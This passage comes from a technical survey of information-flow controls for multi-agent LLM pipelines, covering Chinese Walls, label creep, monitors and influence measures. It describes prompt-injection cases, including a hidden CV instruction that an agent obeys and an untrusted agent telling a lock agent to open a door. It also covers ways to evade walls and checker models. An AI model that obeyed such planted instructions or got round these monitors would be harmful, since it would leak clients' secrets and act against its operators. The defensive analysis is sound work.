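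Reviewed plans need an intransitive policy. The revised purge treats a plan swapped after approval as a violation, so the firm needs a way to prevent swaps. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents in which no party both writes code and runs it, and each approval identifies the exact bytes approved.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies the same idea to actions such as sending an email. Trusted code writes out the whole request, including the recipient, the caller and the session, in a fixed form and computes a keyed digest of it. The approval is valid only for that digest. Just before acting, a separate program recomputes the digest and rejects the request if the agent has changed the recipient since approval.

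### Where the rules conflict

Each rule is reasonable alone, but some conflict. Brewer and Nash's write rule lets a planner that has read only A's files save its plan with those files. The executor may also read A's files, so it can read a plan that has not been reviewed, which the intransitive policy forbids. The firm can fix this by barring the planner from writing to A's files and giving it a separate place for drafts, as in Boebert and Kain's tables.

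The evaluator's verdict is harder to fix. To judge a plan, the evaluator must read the plan, its sources and the scoring criteria. If one of the sources is a web page, a one-word answer from a quarantined model may not be enough to check whether the plan reports it fairly, so suppose the evaluator opens the page itself. The models then treat its verdict differently:

| Model | What happens to the verdict |
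|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | The evaluator files it under (restricted, {A, criteria}), where the planner cannot read it |
| Biba's low-water mark | The verdict is untrusted, so a trusted executor may not act on it |
| Brewer–Nash | The evaluator has read two datasets and may not write a verdict at all |
| Intransitive policy | The evaluator may send it to the executor, and also to the planner if the policy lists that route |

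The two read rules that Capozucca and colleagues proposed do not help. Under the first, the system would not let the evaluator read the criteria, because the evaluator would then lose its permission to write. Under the second, the evaluator could read the criteria but could no longer report its conclusions.

Rearranging the labels cannot remove this conflict, because the verdict is supposed to depend on information that the planner must not read. The firm still needs the short trusted program that passes on only the verdict. This program lowers the verdict's confidentiality label (declassification) and raises its integrity label (endorsement), and the firm must authorize both changes. If a web page misleads the evaluator, the program will pass on the wrong verdict with a trusted label.

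*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a similar job to a separate language model, which receives only the protected records and a proposed output, and returns "SAFE" if the two are unrelated in meaning. This test would not work for the firm's verdicts, which are related to the criteria by design. A model is also riskier than a short program, because anyone who influences the proposed output can try to put instructions in it for the checking model.

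### Reading enough, and revealing little

These rules all forbid actions, and none requires a role to read what its work needs. If the monitor refused every request, the pipeline would obey the whole policy and accomplish nothing. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) address this by proposing that an organisation maximise the expected value of its agents' completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations below a chosen budget. They concede that nobody yet has the data to calibrate the probabilities this requires.

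*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that agents can have too little read access. Its benchmark has 17 agents in seven business domains, and each agent sees only its own domain. Language models broke organisation-wide rules at rates between 14 and 98 per cent, which the paper attributes to their restricted view. A rule-based checker with access to every label and every permitted transfer agreed closely with the benchmark's answers. But the checker is also a fixed program that applies exact rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing more.

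Sometimes it is better to limit what a role sends than what it reads. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a purchasing agent needs to know its company's stock levels and price limits to negotiate with suppliers. The proposed system therefore lets the agent read them and checks its outgoing messages. Checking messages is also difficult, because a message that hints at a deadline can weaken the company's position without quoting any file.

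The models also do not limit how much information permitted verdicts can reveal. Twenty "pass" or "fail" verdicts carry up to 20 bits, enough to identify one of about a million possible sets of criteria.

Ma and Schmid allow much larger releases. Their planner handles protected data through reference numbers, much as FIDES uses variables, but also receives a summary of each item. The summary keeps up to eight fields and cuts each text field at 512 characters, so a simple record could release 4,096 characters. They openly treat this as declassification. Their proof that no protected text reaches the planner covers only the version without summaries, and a separate theorem measures how much the summaries help a hostile planner tell two protected values apart.

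In tests with GPT-4o mini on 496 cases from AgentLeak, a benchmark that also covers leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory, SecureClaw leaked in 3.23 per cent of cases, against 93.95 per cent without a defence. The system in *Faramesh* (2026), which authorizes actions but does not hide data from the agent, also leaked in 93.95 per cent, so checking actions alone did not improve confidentiality inside the pipeline.

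### Weights, session or operator

The Chinese Wall rule depends on a record of what each subject has already accessed, so the firm must decide what counts as a subject. If the subject is the model's weights, Brewer and Nash's staffing theorem applies to models, and a firm with five competing clients needs five models. This is stricter than necessary if nobody trains the model on client data, because opening a file then changes only the session's context.

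A session more closely matches what a model retains from its reading. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) attaches the record to the session. As the agent reads, the session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, and any violation ends the session.

But the next session starts with no history, so an operator could evade the wall by asking one session about A's merger plans and another about B's. Brewer and Nash warned about this kind of evasion with separate programs.

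If the session were the only subject, a result about liability would also no longer hold. *Conversion/Preference Games* (2008) proved that in a company that applies a Chinese Wall to its staff, insider trading can occur only if an employee breaks the company's rules. But an operator who reads the answers from both sessions could trade on them without breaking any rule about reading files.

The human operator is therefore also a subject. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a sales trader who asks a bank's internal assistant to summarise recent activity on a listed company. The reply mentions that the bank's merger team expects to sign an acquisition of that company the following Wednesday. The paper's suggested remedy is to let the assistant read only what its user may read.

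Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions is necessary but not enough for an agent that works for weeks and remembers what it has found. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) discusses this problem for Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and argues that a breach occurs when the agent opens a document behind a wall, even if the lawyer never sees the result. If the agent later moves to a case on the other side of the wall, what it remembers contaminates the new work.

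### Memory, caches and logs

Saved memory lets information outlast a session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people through different messaging services. Each person has a separate transcript, but all sessions share a store of facts and daily logs. A health problem that the owner mentions in private can therefore come up when a manager asks about scheduling. The remedy was to replace the assistant with four agents, one for each trust relationship. The agents share no files and communicate through a single monitored tool.

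A cache can also carry information between sessions. If the firm's server saves its work on A's documents so that it can process the same text faster next time, a session for client B could submit a guess at the text and time the reply. A fast reply would suggest the guess was right. In one of its examples, *L3M* fills a cache for software builds in a stage that has access only to public files, so the cache contains nothing confidential.

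Logs are harder to avoid. Pereyra wants a record of every document an agent retrieves and every context it builds, because a court may ask a law firm to prove that its wall worked. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such a log contains the sensitive data it is meant to protect. In the firm, anyone who reads the full logs for both clients has crossed the wall. Kaptein and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the monitor's decisions while restricting access to the contents.

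### Where to attach the record

The firm should keep a record for everything that can carry information from one job to another:

| Carrier | What the firm records | When the record can end |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The client of the job, fixed before the first read | When the firm deletes the context |
| Memory store, cache or log | The client whose data it holds | When the firm erases the contents |
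| Human operator | Every client whose job the operator has opened | Never |
| Weights | Nothing, as long as no client's data enter training | Not applicable |

A session for client A may start only if the operator's record contains no competitor of A. It may load memory only from A's stores or from stores with no client data. The session's label is fixed from the start, so the monitor can check each read by comparing labels.

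This is Sandhu's scheme with the operator replacing Jane and the session replacing her program. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) describes a working version in an operating system, where a user called Mary works under the name "Mary.Banks.A.Oil.B". The firm needs at least two operators for clients A and B but only one model. If a job starts automatically, whoever receives its output should count as the operator.

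Memory stores also need rules about writing. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies the same policy to memory as to tools. An agent may save a note only if the note's classification, owner, scope and retention period all fit the policy. The operator may still remember a note after it expires, so the operator's record must stay.

The record must be kept outside the agents, or a hostile instruction could make an agent alter it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a control layer that tracks where data came from as it passes between agents and devices, without relying on an agent's own claim about the source. The system passed 191 of 200 test cases, which covered risks such as prompt injection and unauthorized payments.

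The monitor must also be able to consult the record across clients. The system in *Faramesh* can serve several organisations, called tenants, and forbids any decision about one tenant to depend on another's data. If the firm made A and B separate tenants, the system could not bar an operator from A's files for having opened B's. The rule that keeps the tenants' data apart would therefore prevent the system from enforcing a Chinese Wall between them.

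### Why enclawed uses Bell–LaPadula

Some recent systems use fixed labels instead of a record of access. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a hardened version of OpenClaw for a single user in an organisation such as a bank or hospital. He compared seven access-control models and chose Bell–LaPadula for five reasons:

1. The main risk for the intended users is disclosure.
2. Code can compare labels with simple arithmetic and set operations.
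3. Hospitals, banks and governments already sort their data into levels.
4. The host system enforces the labels, and added modules cannot override them.
5. Developers can later add integrity rules without changing the confidentiality labels.

These reasons suit an assistant that may not connect to the public internet. They are weaker for the firm's pipeline, which reads unknown web pages and needs integrity rules from the start. Metere leaves Biba's model for future work.

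He also rejects Brewer–Nash as the main model because he considers it specific to finance, but says it is "easily layered via compartments", by which he means categories. Adding it would be harder than he suggests, because enclawed would also need a user label that rises, like Jane's in Sandhu's scheme. The single user in enclawed already holds the organisation's highest trust level, so a rule based on levels alone will never stop that user from reading a file.

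According to Metere, enclawed passes all 356 of its tests, 95 of which simulate attacks such as forging a signature or altering the log. The tests support the claim that the code resists tampering, but they do not measure how much work an agent can complete under the labels.

### SEAgent's rules about paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework that labels both confidentiality and integrity. SEAgent gives every tool five fixed attributes. Three describe what the tool does and how sensitive the operation is, and the other two record whether its results are personal and whether they are trustworthy.

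While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves among users, agents, tools and databases. One of its rules blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. A similar rule applies to untrusted agents. In one example, a search agent from an unknown developer contains a hidden instruction to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trusted and has permission to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the request because the path began with an untrusted agent.

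On InjecAgent, a set of simulated prompt injections, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in between 7 and 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of attack. None succeeded against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues also tested AgentDojo, and used a third benchmark, API-Bank, to measure ordinary work. They compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model:

| Measure, in per cent | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
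|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.14 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.33 | 53.95 | 74.73 |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.27 | 37.32 | 71.34 |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43 | 37.25 | 67.91 |

SEAgent wrongly flagged only two harmless API-Bank tasks as attacks. Both used Wikipedia, which the testers had labelled untrusted, before recording health data or booking an appointment.

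The zeros depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked, and on rules that Ji and colleagues wrote for the kinds of attack they tested. They did not report how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. This omission matters because their rule about untrusted sources resembles the low-water mark policy, which sharply reduced the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues' basic planner completed. Ji and colleagues relied on a case study for attacks that pass from one agent to another, because no large benchmark existed.

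SEAgent allows an action when no rule matches. Pereyra instead recommends that a law firm's agent skip any document it cannot confirm belongs to the current case, and report the uncertainty. The firm should follow his advice for client files, since one missing rule in SEAgent would allow reads that the wall is meant to block.

SEAgent could enforce a limited wall with two added rules that match file names. One would block any path from A's files to a request for B's, and the other would block the reverse. SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each user request, partly to avoid false alarms. If it later retrieves something from A's files from memory, it also restores the link to the source, so the rules apply again. But an operator could still ask about A in one request and B in the next, and read both answers.

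### The closest systems to a Chinese Wall

No agent system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to enforce Brewer and Nash's rules by name. The closest is the information barrier that Kaptein and colleagues describe. Their policy engine checks every proposed action using the agent's identity, its steps so far and a shared record of what all agents have accessed. If the record shows that an agent has accessed one side of a barrier and the proposed action involves the other side, the policy reports a violation.

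The shared record is necessary because agents delegate work. Suppose an adviser's agent has read about a pending deal and asks a trader's agent for help. The reply may give trading information to an agent that already knows about the deal, even though each agent stayed within its own permissions.

The barrier has no equivalent of Brewer and Nash's write rule, so if an agent copies A's secrets into a file that belongs to neither side, the policy as stated does not prevent an agent working for B from reading them. Kaptein and colleagues also describe the record as covering active tasks, which leaves open whether the barrier remains after a task ends.

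Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, is developing a version of the engine, but Kaptein and colleagues report no test results. The engine's shared record takes time to update, so the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once. For example, two agents acting for the same operator could request A's and B's files at nearly the same moment, and the engine could approve both before either request appeared in the record. Kaptein and colleagues say the most sensitive barriers may need a record that is always up to date, which would slow the work.

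Commercial products take a simpler approach. Intapp, which sells conflict-management software to professional firms, offers one set of walls for people, agents and AI tools. According to Harvey's *Release Notes* (2026), a July update copies a law firm's existing Intapp walls and enforces them when users share material. The firm sets these walls in advance, based on which cases each person may work on. The advisory firm could use the same method because it already knows that A and B compete, but someone would have to assign each operator to a client before anyone opens the first file.

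## Whether labels survive a model's context

The advisory firm's policy requires a label for everything a role writes. For an ordinary program, Denning and Denning's compiler could determine from the program's text which variables each result depended on, so a program that read ten files and copied one could give the copy that file's label. A language model has no such text to inspect. It calculates each output token (a word or part of a word) from the whole context, so any token in the context may affect any token of the reply.

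Therefore, only the join of the labels of everything in the context is certain to be high enough for a reply. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues give each reply the join of the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received, a rule they call sound but possibly too conservative. *SPA* also adds the label of any condition that led to a step, which closes the implicit flows Fenton found but makes labels rise faster. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), how labels should pass through a language model is still unsolved, and the join is the only safe assumption for now.

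Under this rule, labels become more restrictive as data are combined, until nearly everything carries the most restrictive one. This is called label creep. The theorems of Denning, Bell and LaPadula, and Sandhu remain true, but once all the labels are the same, a rule that compares them can only permit everything or forbid everything.

### Eight reads to the top label

Suppose the firm labels its data but has neither a Chinese Wall nor the trusted program that passes on only a verdict. Its three roles keep their contexts from one job to the next. Each context starts trusted at (internal, ∅) and takes the join with whatever the role reads:

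| Read | What the role reads | The role's new label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner: unknown web page | (internal, ∅), untrusted |
| 2 | Planner: client A's merger plans | (restricted, {A}), untrusted |
| 3 | Evaluator: scoring criteria | (restricted, {criteria}), trusted |
| 4 | Evaluator: the plan for A | (restricted, {A, criteria}), untrusted |
| 5 | Planner: the evaluator's review | (restricted, {A, criteria}), untrusted |
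| 6 | Planner: a letter from client B, for the next job | (restricted, {A, B, criteria}), untrusted |
| 7 | Evaluator: the plan for B | (restricted, {A, B, criteria}), untrusted |
| 8 | Executor: the approved plan for B | (restricted, {A, B, criteria}), untrusted |

After eight reads, every message from every role carries the top label. The executor cannot write to client A, client B or the web, because the labels on those channels do not dominate its own. It also cannot take any action that requires a trusted context. A message containing only "Thank you for your letter" has the same label as one that quotes the merger plans.

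A Chinese Wall would refuse the sixth read, but after the fifth, any revised plan for A is already untrusted and carries the category *criteria*, so an executor that reads it cannot send the result to A. A context's label in this lattice can rise at most five times, once for the level, three times for the categories and once for the loss of trust. A larger lattice would allow more rises, but the label still could not fall.

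Much of this restriction is unnecessary. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs from the code of applications that call language models, each made up of an input placed in a prompt and a later operation that it might affect. In 243 pairs (69 per cent), the input did not reach the operation, so a rule that always passes the label on would have been too strict.

### Smaller and separate contexts

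One reply to the objection keeps the join but lets each context read less. The firm can start a new session for each job, and it can put untrusted text in a quarantined model's context, as FIDES does with its hidden variables. Because each label still covers everything its context has read, this gives a guarantee, provided everything that passes between contexts goes through the monitor.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much separation can help. They simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls without running a language model. They divided the calls, some of which depended on the results of others, among several agents. Certain calls introduced a high label, and any agent that received labelled material kept the label permanently. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that either introduced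 the high label or ran under it.

The results depended on how the agents were connected. In a star, all messages pass through a central orchestrator, which picks up the high label and spreads it to agents that didn't need the secret. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal arrangement where agents communicate directly and only when the task requires it. A ring lost about 3 points more than the ideal, and a mesh, where every agent can contact every other, matched it.

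Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents. But the number of links the firm must monitor grows quickly, from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Gregory and colleagues concluded that no arrangement removes the loss altogether. This follows partly from their measure, since a task in which 10 of 20 calls introduce secrets must score at least 50 per cent. The measure also counts calls that carry a high label even if a real policy would have allowed them.

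The firm cannot adopt a mesh, because a direct link from the planner to the executor would let plans skip the evaluator. The intransitive policy requires an intermediary, and labels accumulate at intermediaries. Separation also cannot help when a review actually depends on both A's plan and the criteria.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Another reply is that a model may not need everything in its context. Suppose a search returns two documents that give the population of New York, one from a trusted source and one from an untrusted source. Joining their labels marks the answer as untrusted, even though the trusted document alone was enough to produce it.

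Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use this observation to find a lower label. Let *C* be the set of documents in the context, *L* the join of their labels, *x* the prompt and *y* the model's answer. For any label *L*′ that *L* dominates, let *C*(*L*′) be the documents whose labels *L*′ dominates. The method accepts *L*′ if

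*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*(*L*′)) ≤ λ,

where *U* measures how well the context predicts the answer and λ is the largest drop the firm will tolerate. They used negative perplexity for *U*. Perplexity is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

Suppose the full context gives the tokens of an answer an average probability of 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.25. Without the untrusted document, the average falls to 0.75 and the perplexity rises to about 1.33. With λ = 0.2, the method accepts the lower label. If the average fell to 0.25 instead, the perplexity would be 4, and the method would keep the untrusted label because the answer depended on that document.

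The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The system searches downward from *L* for the lowest labels that pass the test. There may be several, because some labels are incomparable.
3. The application chooses one of them, and the model answers again from only the documents that label allows.
4. The system discards the first answer and returns the second with the lower label.

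The second answer makes the method safer than an estimate of influence. The search in step 2 can make mistakes, and an attacker's document can mislead it. These errors may make the final answer worse, but they cannot put text from an excluded document into it, because the context that produces the answer contains no such text.

The method guarantees where the text of an answer came from, but it does not guarantee noninterference, because the search reads the full context to choose the label. Suppose the search keeps client A's file if it describes a hostile takeover and drops it otherwise. If an answer has a low label, someone working for client B can infer that the takeover is friendly, although the answer contains nothing from A's file. Fenton's program with changing labels leaked its secret in the same way.

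### Seventeen cases out of twenty

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. They compared it with introspection, or asking the model which documents it used.

The first test used invented personal records, scattered and repeated across documents that each had a different label. With 14 documents in the context, there were 16,384 possible sets of labels. The method found exactly the right set for 55 of 64 questions with either model. Introspection was right for 1 of 63 questions with the smaller model and 8 of 63 with the larger.

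The method did less well on news articles, where the join was too strict for 647 of 3,465 questions. It corrected the label in 57 per cent of those cases with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger. In both tests, the system scored possible labels against the dataset's correct answer, which a deployed system would not have. The results also depended heavily on the choice of λ.

The last test consisted of 40 hand-written conversations in which an assistant searched the web, a mailbox or a calendar. In 20 of them a lower label was possible:

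| Model | Cases improved by the method | Cases improved by introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

This is the source of the paper's best-known figure. The abstract reports a more permissive label "over the baseline" in more than 85 per cent of cases. The detailed results show that this is the smaller model's rate of improvement over the join, although the abstract appears to mean improvement over the model's own prediction (introspection). The method beat introspection by eight cases with one model and three with the other, but 20 cases are too few to show how large the advantage would be elsewhere. When a lower label was possible, the second answers matched the reference answers about as closely as the first.

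The method takes extra model calls. With two labels, it needs little more than one test and one new answer, but if every document has its own label, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting documents so that the label never improves, which blocks useful work without leaking anything.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an application that knows in advance which label it needs can skip the search and give the model only documents at or below that label. The firm can usually do this, because it fixes a session's label before the first read. This also closes the gap in the guarantee, since the label no longer depends on what the excluded documents contain.

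*AgentKernel* (2026) takes a similar approach to an agent's memory. Giving every note from a session the same label is sound but too strict for an interactive agent, so the system looks for the lowest labels that still support each note. This requires knowing which source supports which note. If an attacker writes text that obscures this, a note can receive a label that is too low. Using one label for the whole session would avoid this error.

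### Measuring influence by degree

The third reply is to estimate how much a document influenced an answer, rather than whether it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label that marks data from an outside source. It tracks implicit flows as well as text that reappears in the output.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact quantity, geometric information flow. In its main example, an agent screens job applicants, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, which the agent obeys. By this measure, 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

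A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF takes a passage of the context and considers what would happen if someone added a little random noise to its embeddings. Let *U* be the noise, with variance τ in each coordinate, and let *Y* be the next token the model produces. The flow is the mutual information between them,

*I*(*U*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*),

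where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the noise would reduce uncertainty about the next token. If the noise makes no difference to the token, the flow is zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, because it would require averaging over every possible value of the noise. Štorek and colleagues therefore replace the model, near the actual context, with a simpler channel that has a known formula. A matrix records how strongly small changes to the embeddings shift the probabilities of the next token. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the strength of the shift in separate directions, and the score is

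GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ).

A direction with τλ = 3 adds ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. A direction in which changes have no effect adds nothing.

Their main theorem, which they checked in Lean, is

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(τ),

where *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small enough changes. Under that assumption, the score does not underestimate the true flow in the limit of very small noise.

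GIF gives the firm an estimate, but its guarantee is too local to serve as a barrier between clients. The firm wants to know whether an answer would change if A's file described no merger, but the theorem gives no bound for a change as large as replacing one file with another. Even a score of zero leaves the error term, so it does not prove that no information flows at a given noise level. The theorem also covers only one output token at a time, while a secret can be spread over a whole reply. As Štorek and colleagues acknowledge, the Lean proof certifies the mathematics under its assumptions and does not verify any deployed model.

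### GIF on injections and privacy leaks

Štorek and colleagues used the scores only to rank the tokens in a context by influence. They ran six models with published weights on tasks from three benchmarks: AgentDojo and MSB, which contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM, which tests whether a web-browsing agent reveals private data. For each run, they counted how many of the most influential tokens belonged to a known injection or to known private information.

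The figures below give the chance that a run with a violation scored higher than a run without one, averaged over the six models. Guessing would give 0.50. The comparison is with RTBAS, a method based on a model's attention scores, which show how heavily it weights each earlier token:

| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | GIF, top 50 tokens | RTBAS, top 5 tokens | RTBAS, top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
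| AgentDojo | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

GIF was clearly better than attention, but it was weaker on privacy leaks than on injections, and the wall between A and B is meant to prevent leaks. The test also relied on knowing in advance which tokens were harmful.

A more practical version highlights the one to three most influential passages and asks another language model whether to allow the action. Across detection measures, this model scored 0.97 to 1.22 times what it scored when it read the whole run. On the two injection benchmarks, highlighting a single passage cut its token use by 63 to 73 per cent. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters could also calculate the influence scores for runs by a model 200 times its size with almost no loss of accuracy. This helps a firm that rents a model and cannot inspect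 its internals, but the theorem then applies to the small model, not the rented one.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests replacing fixed labels with measured amounts of influence. The firm would then need a threshold below which it ignores a flow, but small flows add up. For the role whose rate of "yes" answers rises from 60 to 70 per cent when client A is planning a merger, each answer carries only about 0.008 bits of information about the plan if the two cases are equally likely beforehand. A threshold of 0.01 bits would let every answer through, and an outsider who collected enough of them could learn whether A is planning a merger.

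### Labelling ordinary text

All three replies assume that the inputs already have correct labels, and some do. Siddiqui and colleagues mention company mail servers that mark messages from outside, and document systems such as SharePoint that store sensitivity labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* lets people register who may receive their data, or infers this from their contacts and existing access lists. It initially treats every record in the private store as sensitive. The only safe label for an unlabelled document is the most restrictive one, so label creep begins with the first read from an unlabelled archive.

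Classical systems labelled whole files, but one file often contains both sensitive and harmless information. A letter from client A may contain its public postal address, a routine invoice query and the price it will offer for another company. A single label for the letter must cover the price, so a role that reads the letter only for the address also takes on the price's label. Labelling each paragraph would avoid this, but someone has to decide where one piece of information ends and the next begins. For web pages, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling text by the site it came from.

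The same fact can also appear under two labels. On the day A announces its takeover, the target's name is public on a news site but still restricted in A's file. If both are in the context, Siddiqui and colleagues' method can regenerate the answer from the news site and give it the lower label. The lower label is correct once the takeover is announced. Before then, the site might carry only a rumour, and a planner that had read A's file could reveal that the rumour was true by choosing to search for it.

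Labelling by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested a model that sorts documents into security categories and subcategories. Two reviewers labelled 200 samples without seeing the earlier labels or the model's answers, and agreed on 197. In 15 of the 25 cases where the model's answer differed from the benchmark label, the reviewers judged the benchmark label wrong. With these labels corrected and five ambiguous samples removed, the model made 18 errors in the remaining 195, an accuracy of 90.8 per cent. At that rate the firm would mislabel about 92 of every 1,000 files, and a single restricted file labelled as public is enough to cause a leak.

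A classifier may also score well without learning what makes a document sensitive. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) uses US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, whose text often still contains classification codes and distribution notices. A classifier trained on such text can score well by spotting these markings, but it would then fail on a client's letter, which has none. According to the paper, earlier studies of these cables generally did not report how they removed the markings.

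Ji and colleagues compared labels from OpenAI's o1 with people's labels for 80 tools. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.95 overall but 0.77 on the tools' sensitivity. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as low in sensitivity, whereas people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site.

A model that labels documents must also read them, so an attacker can try to change a page's label by writing "this page is trusted" in it. The firm can avoid this by setting integrity labels from a document's origin, which ordinary code can check. Confidentiality labels are harder to set, because a file's origin shows whose secrets it may contain but not whether it contains any. The safest default is to label everything from client A (restricted, {A}) and let a person lower the label.

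### When sanitized text can be traced

Brewer and Nash assumed that a firm can disguise company information well enough that anyone may safely read it. Whether the disguise works depends on what else its readers can find out. Suppose the firm removes client A's name from a note and files it as sanitized: "An oil company with about 4,000 staff plans to buy a pipeline operator before the summer." A role working for client B is allowed to read the note and can search the web for the staff numbers of oil companies. If the search identifies A, the role has learned A's secret without opening a forbidden file, and the record of past access contains no violation.

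Each detail narrows the list of companies the note could be about. Six details that each halve the list are enough to pick out one company from 64. The firm has only two clients in this class, so anyone who knows that the note concerns one of them needs only one detail that fits A and not B. A human analyst could also identify the company this way, but a language model can quickly check many notes against many public sources.

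Measures of information flow do not detect this kind of inference. In another of Štorek and colleagues' examples, an agent rewrites a user's private notes as a public comment that names a neighbour but leaves out his address. GIF assigns the address a flow of zero because it measures only what passes through the agent. A reader may still be able to use the name to look up the address elsewhere.

None of these experiments measured how often a model can identify the source of a disguised document, so the firm has no error rate to rely on. It should therefore treat sanitization as declassification and keep A's label on a note until someone authorizes its release. Before authorizing release, the firm can give the note to a model that has web access but none of A's files, and ask which company the note describes. If the model answers correctly, the disguise has failed, but even after a wrong answer,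 another attempt could still succeed.

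## Information held in a model's weights

The advisory firm's policy keeps no record for the model's weights, on condition that no client's data enter training. The firm has good reason to want to drop that condition, because a model usually handles a company's documents better after training on similar ones. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a company in a similar position, which wants to train a coding assistant on its private code although each engineer may read only part of that code. Training on all of it may reveal code to engineers who have no permission to see it, but training only on what everyone may read makes the assistant's suggestions worse.

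### Why no part of the weights is client A's file

In training, a program shows the model a document, measures how badly the model predicts the text, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. With θ for the weights, *d* for the document, ℓ for the error and η for the size of the step, one step is

θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, *d*),

where ∇ℓ shows how the error changes with each weight. Every document changes many of the same weights, and the size of each change depends on what earlier documents did to them.

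Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0, and each document contains one number, *d*. With an error of ½(*w* − *d*)² and a learning rate η = ½, each training step moves *w* halfway to the document's number. Client A's document contains 10, so *w* moves to 5. Client B's contains 4, so *w* then moves to 4.5. No separate part of the final weight holds A's information, but the weight still depends on it. If A's number had been 6, *w* would have ended at 3.5. Anyone who knows B's number and the training rule can work backwards from 4.5 to A's 10.

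A real model has billions of weights and learns from far more documents, so reversing the arithmetic is harder. But there is still no way to label some of the weights as A's and others as B's. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from a model's general abilities without damaging the model.

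### How the formal models treat a trained model

Suppose the firm trains its shared model on both clients' files and on the evaluator's past reviews. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, the weights are an object made from all these data, so their label is the join, (restricted, {A, B, criteria}). Every session computes its replies from the weights, so it reads them. In the earlier example, the firm's three roles needed eight reads to reach this label, but now they start with it. The planner may also have learned the scoring criteria, although they never entered its context.

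Brewer and Nash's read rule would block a training program from reading company B's files after it had read those of a competitor, A. If the firm exempts the program, every session of the model breaches the separation before its first request, because the weights were trained on both companies' files. Starting a new session doesn't help, since it uses the same weights. In Sandhu's lattice, the weights would be labeled SYSHIGH, and no subject may read objects with that label.

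The noninterference theorem that Garby and colleagues proved for agents does not rule out leaks from a model's weights, because it compares two runs of the same model on different inputs. A secret in the weights is the same in both runs, so the theorem holds even if the model recites it. In their language, an ordinary program can clear the conversation, ask a public question and get a reply with the lowest label. If the model learned A's merger plans in training, the reply could contain them.

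Tiwari and colleagues fill this gap by varying the training data instead. They divide the data *D* into security domains *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, such as one for each client. Let *a* be the set of domains a user may read, and let *M*_D(*a*, *x*) be the probabilities of all possible answers to a query *x* after training on *D*. The model satisfies noninterference for *a* if, for every query and any two collections *D* and *D*′,

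if *d*ⱼ = *d*′ⱼ for every *j* in *a*, then *M*_D(*a*, *x*) = *M*_D′(*a*, *x*).

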